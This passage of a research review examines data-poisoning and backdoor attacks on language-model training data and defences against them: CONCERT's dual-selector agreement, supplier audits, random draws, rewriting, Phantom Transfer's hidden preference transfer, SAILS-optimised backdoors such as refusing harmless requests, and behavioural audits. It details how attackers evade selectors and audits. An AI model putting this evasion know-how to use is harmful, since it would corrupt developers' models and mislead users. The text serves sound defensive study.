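| Enrichment with DEITA alone | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| Enrichment with CONCERT | 0.67 | 0 |
| Reduction in harm after fine-tuning | 75% | 100% |
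| Fine-tuning seeds | 1 | 3 |
| Clean data kept by CONCERT | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| Clean data kept by the partner alone | 51.4% | 60.1% |

Both enrichment figures are well below what a random partner would produce, so the partners ranked the poisoned records low. For false facts, an enrichment of 0.67 means about 50 of the 500 poisoned records were still among the 825 selected. DEITA alone would have kept about 270.

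For each of the three seeds, Ren and colleagues found no insecure code in 90 test outputs. The models' ability to write working code hardly changed. But these models, like the attacked ones, weren't trained on exactly the final selection, from which CONCERT removed all the poison. The 75% reduction for false facts is less certain because it comes from a single seed.

The main argument for using CONCERT instead of switching to its partner, AlpaGasus, is that CONCERT keeps more of the clean data. AlpaGasus alone had a lower enrichment for false facts (0.17) than CONCERT, but it would have dropped nearly half of the records that made DEITA worth using.

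These retention figures are surprisingly high, because CONCERT would keep only about 39% of the records in DEITA's top 15% if the two rankings were unrelated. Unless "high-value" refers to a different group of records, DEITA and its partners must have agreed about most good clean records and disagreed mainly about the poison. That pattern is ideal for a defence, but it is not the same as a low correlation over the whole pool.

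The extra scoring is practical for fine-tuning data. On a pool of about 5,500 records, AlpaGasus took 0.97 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and DEITA took 0.069 hours. The total of 1.04 hours doesn't include the other candidate selectors, which the developer also has to run over the pool before choosing a partner. AlpaGasus would need about 176 hours to score a million records of similar length, so a second selector that slow would take far too long on web-scale pretraining data.

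### An attacker who aims at both selectors

CONCERT doesn't rely on keeping the partner selector secret. Ren and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who knows both selectors and the rule for combining them. The attacker again chooses among up to 32 drafts of each record, but now submits the draft for which the worse of the two selectors' ranks is best.

No insecure code got through, even with 32 drafts. If one draft in a hundred satisfied both selectors, the best of 32 independent drafts would succeed about 28% of the time, so the generator must have produced such drafts very rarely or never. For false facts, choosing among drafts raised enrichment under CONCERT from 0.44 to 0.56, but the attack was already weak on the pool used for that test, with an enrichment of 1.64 under DEITA alone. Both tests stopped at selection, so they don't show how the remaining poison would affect a model.

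The attacker could only choose among drafts from a fixed generator. Nobody has tested CONCERT against a more capable attacker, who would score a draft with both selectors, revise whatever lowered the worse of its two ranks, and repeat.

An attacker supplying insecure code might find it hard to satisfy both IFD and DEITA. A vaguer request makes the code less predictable, which raises its IFD, but DEITA also tends to rate such a request as less complex. False facts may be easier to get past DEITA and AlpaGasus, since an answer can be detailed and well written but contain an error the grader can't detect, so the supplier could concentrate on obscure facts.

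The closest evidence on writing text to score well on two rankings at once comes from document search. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) attacked a system that retrieves documents for a chatbot to use in its answers. Each attack planted a pair of documents and succeeded if both were among the top five results for a chosen question. Of 50 attacks, 19 succeeded when the system ranked 67,941 documents by similarity of meaning alone, but none did when it combined that score with one for matching keywords.

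Thornton then optimised the documents for both scores at once, and 20% to 44% of the attacks succeeded. An attacker can therefore satisfy both rankings. But these trials used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the planted ones had far fewer competitors, and the results don't measure how much protection the second ranking still gave.

In another of Thornton's tests, on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, adding keyword matching as a second ranking gave no protection. All 25 attacks got both documents retrieved with or without it, although the attacker had optimised the documents only for similarity of meaning. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice. The system used a weighted average of the two scores, so a rule that used the worse of each document's two ranks might have done better.

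### When both selectors miss the same poison

Requiring selectors to agree does not protect against poison that they all rank highly. DEITA and IFD each concentrated false facts by a factor of about 3.6, so much of the poison would probably have passed if IFD had been the partner in the false-fact test. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that not every pair is safe, and say their comparison of partners confirmed this.

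Quality scorers may share more weaknesses with each other than most selectors do, because they reward similar writing. Records that Li and colleagues optimised only for DataMan also did better than ordinary poison under DEITA and QuRater, so a developer who required DataMan and DEITA to agree would probably have admitted many of them. The researchers didn't test any such combination.

Li and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why a quality filter can miss this kind of poison. If turning honest records into poison changes each record's quality score by at most δ, the share of poisoned records above any threshold is at least the share of original records that beat that threshold by δ or more. So if many honest records pass by that margin, many of their poisoned versions will pass too.

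The same argument applies to two selectors. If an honest record ranks in the top 5% of both, and inserting a false date worsens neither rank by more than 10 percentage points, the altered record is still in the top 15% of both. It would therefore make the cutoff under CONCERT with a 15% budget. CONCERT can exclude such a record only if the false date itself makes its rank much worse under at least one selector.

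This is also a problem when a pool contains several payloads, because the developer has to choose one partner for the whole pool. IFD works well with DEITA against insecure code but poorly against false facts. AlpaGasus works well against false facts, but its effect on insecure code is unknown. Requiring all three to agree would cover both payloads, but the looser cutoff would also admit more mediocre records.

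### Does low correlation find the right partner?

CONCERT uses correlation to choose a partner because a developer can compute it without knowing which records are poisoned. But correlation over a whole pool is weak evidence about a small group of records within it.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 records, 10 of them poisoned. Two selectors both put the 10 poisoned records at the top but rank the other 990 in unrelated orders. The correlation between their rankings is only about 0.03, so they would look like an excellent pair, but CONCERT would keep all 10 poisoned records. Two other selectors could agree about nearly every clean record and disagree only about the poisoned ones. They would be a much better pair, but their high correlation would make them look worse.

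The experiments barely tested the method of choosing a partner. In the code test, IFD was the only candidate. In the false-fact test, two of the three candidates, AlpaGasus and LESS, excluded nearly all the poison on their own, so a random choice would have found a good partner two times in three.

More generally, a method that looks only at the selectors' scores cannot detect an error that all the selectors share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for groups of models that grade a language model's answers. Suppose two graders both give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 4 and both graders may have overrated it by the same amount. The grades and the level of disagreement are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires outside information, such as an expert's check, or an assumption about how the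 graders make mistakes.

For data selection, the outside information could be a set of known poisoned records. A developer could score them with every candidate selector and choose a partner that ranks them low and keeps most of the useful clean data. Unlike CONCERT, this would require labelled poison, and it would work only for payloads similar to those the developer included. It would still be more informative than correlation, which can't distinguish a selector that penalises insecure code from one that assigns random numbers.

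### How much do larger ensembles help?

Adding more selectors helps less when they make similar mistakes. For J graders whose errors are equally large, Afrin and Shihab give the number of independent graders that would make their average equally reliable:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here, ρ is the average correlation between the graders' errors. In one test, four graders were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. The researchers didn't know the true quality of every answer, so they measured errors against another model's scores. Mistakes in those scores would look like errors shared by all four graders, so the four may have been worth somewhat more than 1.5 independent graders.

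Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five graders. For each of 120 school mathematics problems, a small language model wrote 32 answers and the graders were used to choose one. Judging each answer by its lowest grade, which resembles CONCERT's worse-rank rule, led to a correct choice on 13 problems, compared with 12 for averaging the grades and 9 for using the best single grader. These differences are too small to favor any method. Using the lowest grade helps when one grader gives a bad answer a very low grade, as IFD did with insecure code, and the mathematics graders may rarely have done so.

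Ensembles have had some success against deliberate manipulation. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) tested committees of language models that judge text. Committees that mixed different kinds of models resisted attacks significantly better than committees of one kind. Against mixed committees of five, four attacks succeeded between 15.3% and 26.8% of the time. With seven members, the range fell to between 10.2% and 19.3%. Even a 10% success rate could be enough for a data supplier, who loses little when a record fails and can submit more.

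*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion about reward models. Combining several reduced the problem of models earning high scores without giving better answers, but it didn't prevent several of the exploits the researchers examined. According to Afrin and Shihab, the paper also found more benefit in combining reward models that differed before fine-tuning than in combining ones that differed only in their fine-tuning. A developer might therefore gain little from two quality scorers built on the same base model.

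### Choosing at random

Randomness is another way to deny an attacker a fixed target. The 2019 review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes an active learning defence that uses randomness when choosing which examples people should label, meant to counter attacks that place poison where the classifier is most uncertain. Zhi and colleagues suggested randomising or combining selection rules but didn't test either.

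Their results suggest that switching at random between the entropy and least confidence rules would give almost no protection, because poison optimised for the entropy rule did even better under least confidence. Including the margin rule, which selected much less of the poison, would help more.

In the insecure-code test, random switching would have been a weaker defence than requiring agreement. If the developer had tossed a coin to choose between DEITA and IFD, the selection would have contained either all 93 poisoned records or none, an average of 46.5. Drawing 223 records at random from DEITA's top 446 would give the same average, an enrichment of about 3.3, and would also discard half of the clean records in that group. CONCERT kept none of the poison because IFD could block every poisoned record. But when no available selector penalises the payload, a completely random draw is safer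 than agreement because it leaves the poison's expected share of the data unchanged.

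## Which defences work without trusting any score?

A developer who doubts every score can still check where the records came from, choose among them at random, rewrite them, or test the model after training. Each approach has stopped or weakened some poisoning attacks in experiments, but one recent attack survived almost everything researchers did to its text.

### Counting how often each supplier is chosen

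The CONCERT defence that Ren and colleagues proposed includes an audit of suppliers. It ignores the content of the records and counts how many of each supplier's records the selector picked. Suppose a supplier contributes n of the N records in a pool, and the selector keeps k. If the supplier's records are no better or worse than anyone else's, the number selected should vary like the number of red balls in a handful of k, taken from a bag of N balls of which n are red. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each count x:

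P(x) = C(n, x) · C(N − n, k − x) / C(N, k)

Here, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The audit adds the probabilities of the observed count and every higher count. The sum is a p-value, the probability that chance alone would favor the supplier at least this much.

In the insecure-code experiment, DEITA kept 223 of 1,488 records. If one supplier had written all 93 poisoned records, a random selection of the same size would have included about 14 of them (93 × 223 / 1,488), and usually between 7 and 21. DEITA chose all 93, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁵.

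When a developer tests 20 suppliers, at least one will probably have a p-value below 5% by luck, so Ren and colleagues try two standard corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of suppliers, then relaxes the limit slightly for each p-value after that. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method flags more suppliers and limits the expected share of flagged suppliers whose success was only luck.

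The researchers checked the false-alarm rate by shuffling the records among equal-sized imaginary suppliers 1,000 times, keeping the poisoned pool and the selector's choices fixed. With Holm's method, the audit flagged at least one supplier in 2.9% to 5.1% of the shuffles, about as often as the method allows.

That result shows that the arithmetic works, but real suppliers are not random mixtures of records. Suppose an honest vendor specialises in detailed programming answers and contributes 200 records to a pool of 10,000. If the selector keeps 15% of the pool, about 30 of the vendor's records would be selected by chance. If it picks 60 because they are good, the p-value is below one in a million, and the audit flags the vendor. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat a flag as a reason to review a supplier's records, not as evidence of malice. The reviewer then has to separate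 good records from gamed ones, which the selector failed to do, but has far fewer records to read.

### How an attacker can avoid the audit

An attacker can spread the poison over several suppliers. When the attacker used six, the Benjamini–Hochberg version of the audit had a detection rate of 48.25% for false facts and 33.83% for insecure code. With Holm's method, the rates were 28.5% and 17.25%. These percentages fit an average over six suppliers in 200 trials, so they are probably the share of the attacker's suppliers that the audit flagged. If so, the chance of catching at least one was higher.

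An attacker who splits the poison among suppliers also has to mix in ordinary records. A supplier who sent only 15 insecure records and had all 15 selected would stand out, because the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a trillion. But suppose 12 suppliers each provide 124 of the 1,488 records, and six of them include 15 or 16 poisoned ones. DEITA would select all the poison and about 9% of the clean records, so each of the six would have about 26 records selected, compared with 19 expected by chance. The probability of that happening by chance is about 4%, and Holm's method would require a p-value below 0.4% to flag the first supplier.

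The audit also misses poison that can work without being selected at an unusually high rate. DEITA kept refusals at slightly less than the average rate, so a supplier of refusals would have passed. The audit also depends on accurate records of who supplied what, which a developer may have for purchased data but not for comments on web pages.

For the web, Graf and colleagues suggest using the structure of a page instead. A developer could remove all user comments before extracting the text, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. The developer could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Removing comments would block this route however well the attacker writes, but would also discard useful discussions. Website owners could require accounts or limit how quickly people can post. WordPress appeared on 85%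 of the pages with comments in the team's larger count, so changing its default settings could affect many sites. Graf and colleagues tested none of these measures.

### Choosing at random

An attacker cannot raise a record's chance of selection if the developer draws the training set at random. When Ren and colleagues replaced LESS with a random draw of the same size, the enrichment of refusals fell from 5.18 to 1.11, and the trained model refused 1% of harmless requests instead of 19%.

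Random selection left the poisoned refusals at about a tenth of the data, the same share as in the pool, whereas they made up roughly half of what LESS chose. At a tenth, they hardly affected the model. This defence therefore suits payloads that ordinary records can outweigh, as long as the attacker doesn't supply a large part of the pool.

Random selection also forces an attacker to submit more records when the attack depends on the number of poisoned records in training. If a simple backdoor needs 250, a supplier facing a random 15% draw has to submit about 1,700, whereas a supplier who can get every record past a selector has to submit only 250.

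A developer who draws data at random gives up whatever the selector would have added. For MoNA and H-MSAE, that was about 1 to 6 points in average benchmark scores, but some other selectors did no better than a random draw, or did worse. A developer should therefore measure a selector's advantage on its own data before accepting the risk of using it. On the open web, a purely random draw isn't realistic, because much of the text is junk and filters discard around 90% of it.

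A developer could also use the score to discard the lower-scoring half of the pool and draw at random from the rest. Even if all the poison were in the higher-scoring half, its share would only double, whereas top-k selection that keeps 15% of the pool can multiply it by 6.67. This method would keep some of the benefit of selection, but nobody seems to have tested how much.

### Rewriting the text

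Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They placed four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the quality filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

The last column gives the number of poisoned pages an attacker would need for one to survive rewriting, on average.

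| Poison | What the test looked for | Survived | Pages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% | 83 |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% | 100 |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% | 15 |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful answer | 70.0% | 1.4 |
| Claims that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% | 1.5 |

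Rewriting works well against poison that depends on exact strings, which a paraphrase need not keep, but it largely preserves poison whose harm lies in the meaning. Most of the harmful answers lost their trigger, which should prevent the backdoor from forming, but a model could still learn from the answers themselves.

Rewriting may also weaken the surviving claims by removing their question-and-answer layout. Only 34.3% of the pages kept both the claim and this layout. In the team's training experiments, the largest model still favored the attacker's company by 2.2 points after instruction tuning when the claims had the layout, but not when they had no labels. The team did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

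A developer could also have the rewriter correct mistakes. The defence would then depend on the rewriter's knowledge, much as AlpaGasus depends on its grader's, and obscure false claims would be the most likely to survive.

### Poison that survives rewriting

Graf and colleagues tested poison with a visible payload, such as a claim or a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed the visible payload before training and found that the poison still worked. Their attack gives a model a preference for a person, country or religion, using training data that never mentions it.

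They had one language model, the teacher, answer ordinary prompts briefly while favoring the target. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that a language-model judge flagged as hinting at it. The remaining answers, such as temperature conversions and corrected sentences, looked like data for teaching a model to be concise. The researchers fine-tuned other models, the students, on these answers and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favorite country, leader or religion.

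The experiments used the 52,000 prompts of the Alpaca dataset, four targets (the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and Catholicism) and four student models. When Google's Gemma 3 was the teacher, the students named the target in 51% of their answers on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean answers. (The paper gives 51% as the average for all 32 runs, but in its tables this figure matches only the 16 runs that used Gemma's data.) The preference for the target also passed between unrelated models, for example from Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In earlier work on this effect, known as subliminal learning, the effect nearly vanished when teacher and student came from different families.

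The table gives the average after each defence over the same 16 target-student combinations. All the poisoned answers came from Gemma 3.

| Defence | Answers that named the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Removing 10% of the examples at random | 56% |
| Removing examples with unusually frequent words | 52% |
| The same, using clean answers from the same teacher for comparison | 53% |
| Removing examples a language-model judge finds suspicious | 53% |
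| The same, with the judge told the target and how the attack works | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 36% |

Removing examples at random, as a control, gave a result five points from the undefended one, so the small differences in the other rows could be chance. Only paraphrasing had a clear effect, and it left most of the preference in place.

The filters failed because none flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about as often as the uninformed versions flagged clean ones. The same methods did work on other attacks. The word-frequency filter and the uninformed judge each caught every example of a backdoor with an odd trigger word. A judge given a full description of another covert attack removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

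Besides the six defences in the table, Draganov and colleagues tried five more on one student, GPT-4.1 Mini, for a total of 11. Four looked for unusual groups of examples in an embedding of the text, and the student still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the same four poisons, which a real developer wouldn't have. It stopped the preference for Stalin completely, but the other three targets still appeared in 34% to 56% of answers.

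Nobody knows exactly how the preference passes from one model to another. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining to associate faint patterns of wording and framing with particular subjects. A teacher model that favours a subject might leave those patterns throughout its answers, too weakly for any one answer to look suspicious. This would explain why the effect occurs between unrelated models and partly survives paraphrasing.

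### When Phantom Transfer weakens

Adding clean data should weaken the preference if the developer has enough data it can trust, because the attack depends on the share of poisoned examples. In one set of experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. But for the simple backdoors in the pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share.

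The effect also depends on how open-ended the prompts are. After training on five thousand answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, a student named the target more than half the time. With moderately open-ended prompts, the figure stayed below 20%. A sum has only one right answer, so the teacher's response has little room to vary.

Results also varied by model and target, so an attacker can't count on passing a particular preference to a particular model. Data that GPT-4.1 wrote to favor Stalin had almost no effect, perhaps because GPT-4.1 resisted the role. After training on Gemma's data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%.

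In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. That fits a developer who buys a whole dataset from one vendor or generates it with a compromised model, but not one who mixes many suppliers' records. The researchers also didn't run a selector. DEITA rewards detailed answers, so it would probably rank the attack's very short answers low. But if a supplier got such records past a selector, enrichment would raise the poisoned share, which would help this attack more than it helps the simple backdoors.

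### Attackers can select data too

Attackers can also use data selection, to find the most damaging training records. *Pick Your Poison* describes SAILS, a method that does this for backdoors. The attacker fine-tunes trial models on different small sets of poisoned records, measures how well each backdoor works, and trains a predictor on the results. The predictor then scores hundreds of thousands of other sets, and the attacker tests only the most promising in further trials.

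The next table gives the success rates for three backdoors in Llama 3 8B. Each model trained on two to five poisoned records and 100 or 200 clean ones. Every method except the one in the first row had 1,500 trials and submitted the best set it found.

| How the attacker chose the poison | Refuse harmless requests | Print a destructive command | Agree to harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
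| At random, average result | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Best of 1,500 sets ranked by influence | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The influence method scores each record separately and adds up the scores, but records can work better together than apart. In the refusal experiment, the researchers built a set by adding whichever record helped most at each step. The backdoor worked 0% of the time with two records, 33% with three, and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single record had no effect. A filter that judges one record at a time could therefore miss a dangerous combination.

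A random draw should usually break up such combinations. With a 15% budget, the chance that all four records survive is 0.15⁴, or about 0.05%. The attacker could submit many more records to improve the odds. Nobody has tested the method against random selection.

Adding clean data protected less reliably. When the researchers doubled the clean data and computed every training update from the whole dataset, the backdoors stopped working. With updates based on small batches, which is how developers normally train, the backdoors' success rate still reached 71% in some runs.

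The trials need a replica of the developer's training process, including similar clean data. The computing costs an estimated $75 to $150. The attack also worked on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that the researchers could fine-tune only through a paid service. With 200 trials, they found two records that planted a refusal backdoor with 72% success, compared with 16% for an average random pair. Poison chosen for Llama 3 8B worked less reliably on other models. It beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for two of the three backdoors, and on only four for the third.

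The researchers did not test their chosen sets against any defence. Their results still matter for evaluating defences, because a defence that withstands randomly chosen poison has been tested against an average attack success rate of 24%, not the 77% that the chosen sets achieved. Ren and colleagues' supplier chose drafts for their scores, not for their effect on the model, but a supplier could try to choose for both.

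### Testing the trained model

Testing the finished model for the harm itself can reveal it however the poison got in, but only if the tests measure the affected behaviour. MMLU and HumanEval did not detect the harm in Ren and colleagues' experiments because a model that refuses ordinary requests can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly, and a program with a security hole usually produces the right output.

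Behavioural tests would have caught the same attacks easily. If a model writes insecure code in 57% of its answers to a certain type of request, the chance that five such requests all produce safe code is 0.43⁵, or about 1.5%. The developer needs a test for each kind of harm, such as sending harmless requests to see whether the model refuses them, or running a security scanner on the code it writes.

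A drop in capability scores can sometimes be a sign of poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after training on Gemma's clean answers, but averaged 29% after training on Gemma's poisoned answers. When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the score fell only from 77% to about 75%. To notice even the larger drop, a developer would need a model trained on comparable clean data, and they still couldn't tell from the score what preference the model had learned.

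Draganov and colleagues also tried audits designed to expose hidden behaviour. In one, they asked models directly about their preferences and had GPT-5 judge whether the replies were suspicious. GPT-5 flagged every evaluation of the models with a plain preference for Reagan, but also 30% of the evaluations of an unpoisoned model. In another, they wrote the beginning of a reply about the model's loyalties and let the model continue, with mixed results. Petri, an automated system in which one language model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

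Backdoors were harder to find. The researchers made a version of the attack in which the student favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. This version survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing of the data, and the direct questions and prepared openings were much less effective against it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never use it. The backdoored models in *Pick Your Poison* also showed the planted behaviour on fewer than 5% of ordinary prompts.

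Examining the model's internals might help, since it doesn't require guessing the trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, but did not test this on their own attack.

If a test reveals harmful behaviour, the developer still has to find where it came from. One way is to leave out one supplier's records at a time, fine-tune the model again, and see when the behaviour disappears. This is practical for small datasets, because a trial in *Pick Your Poison* took between 3 and 40 minutes on one processor. An attacker who had spread the poison over six suppliers would again be harder to catch, because leaving out any one supplier would remove only a sixth of it.
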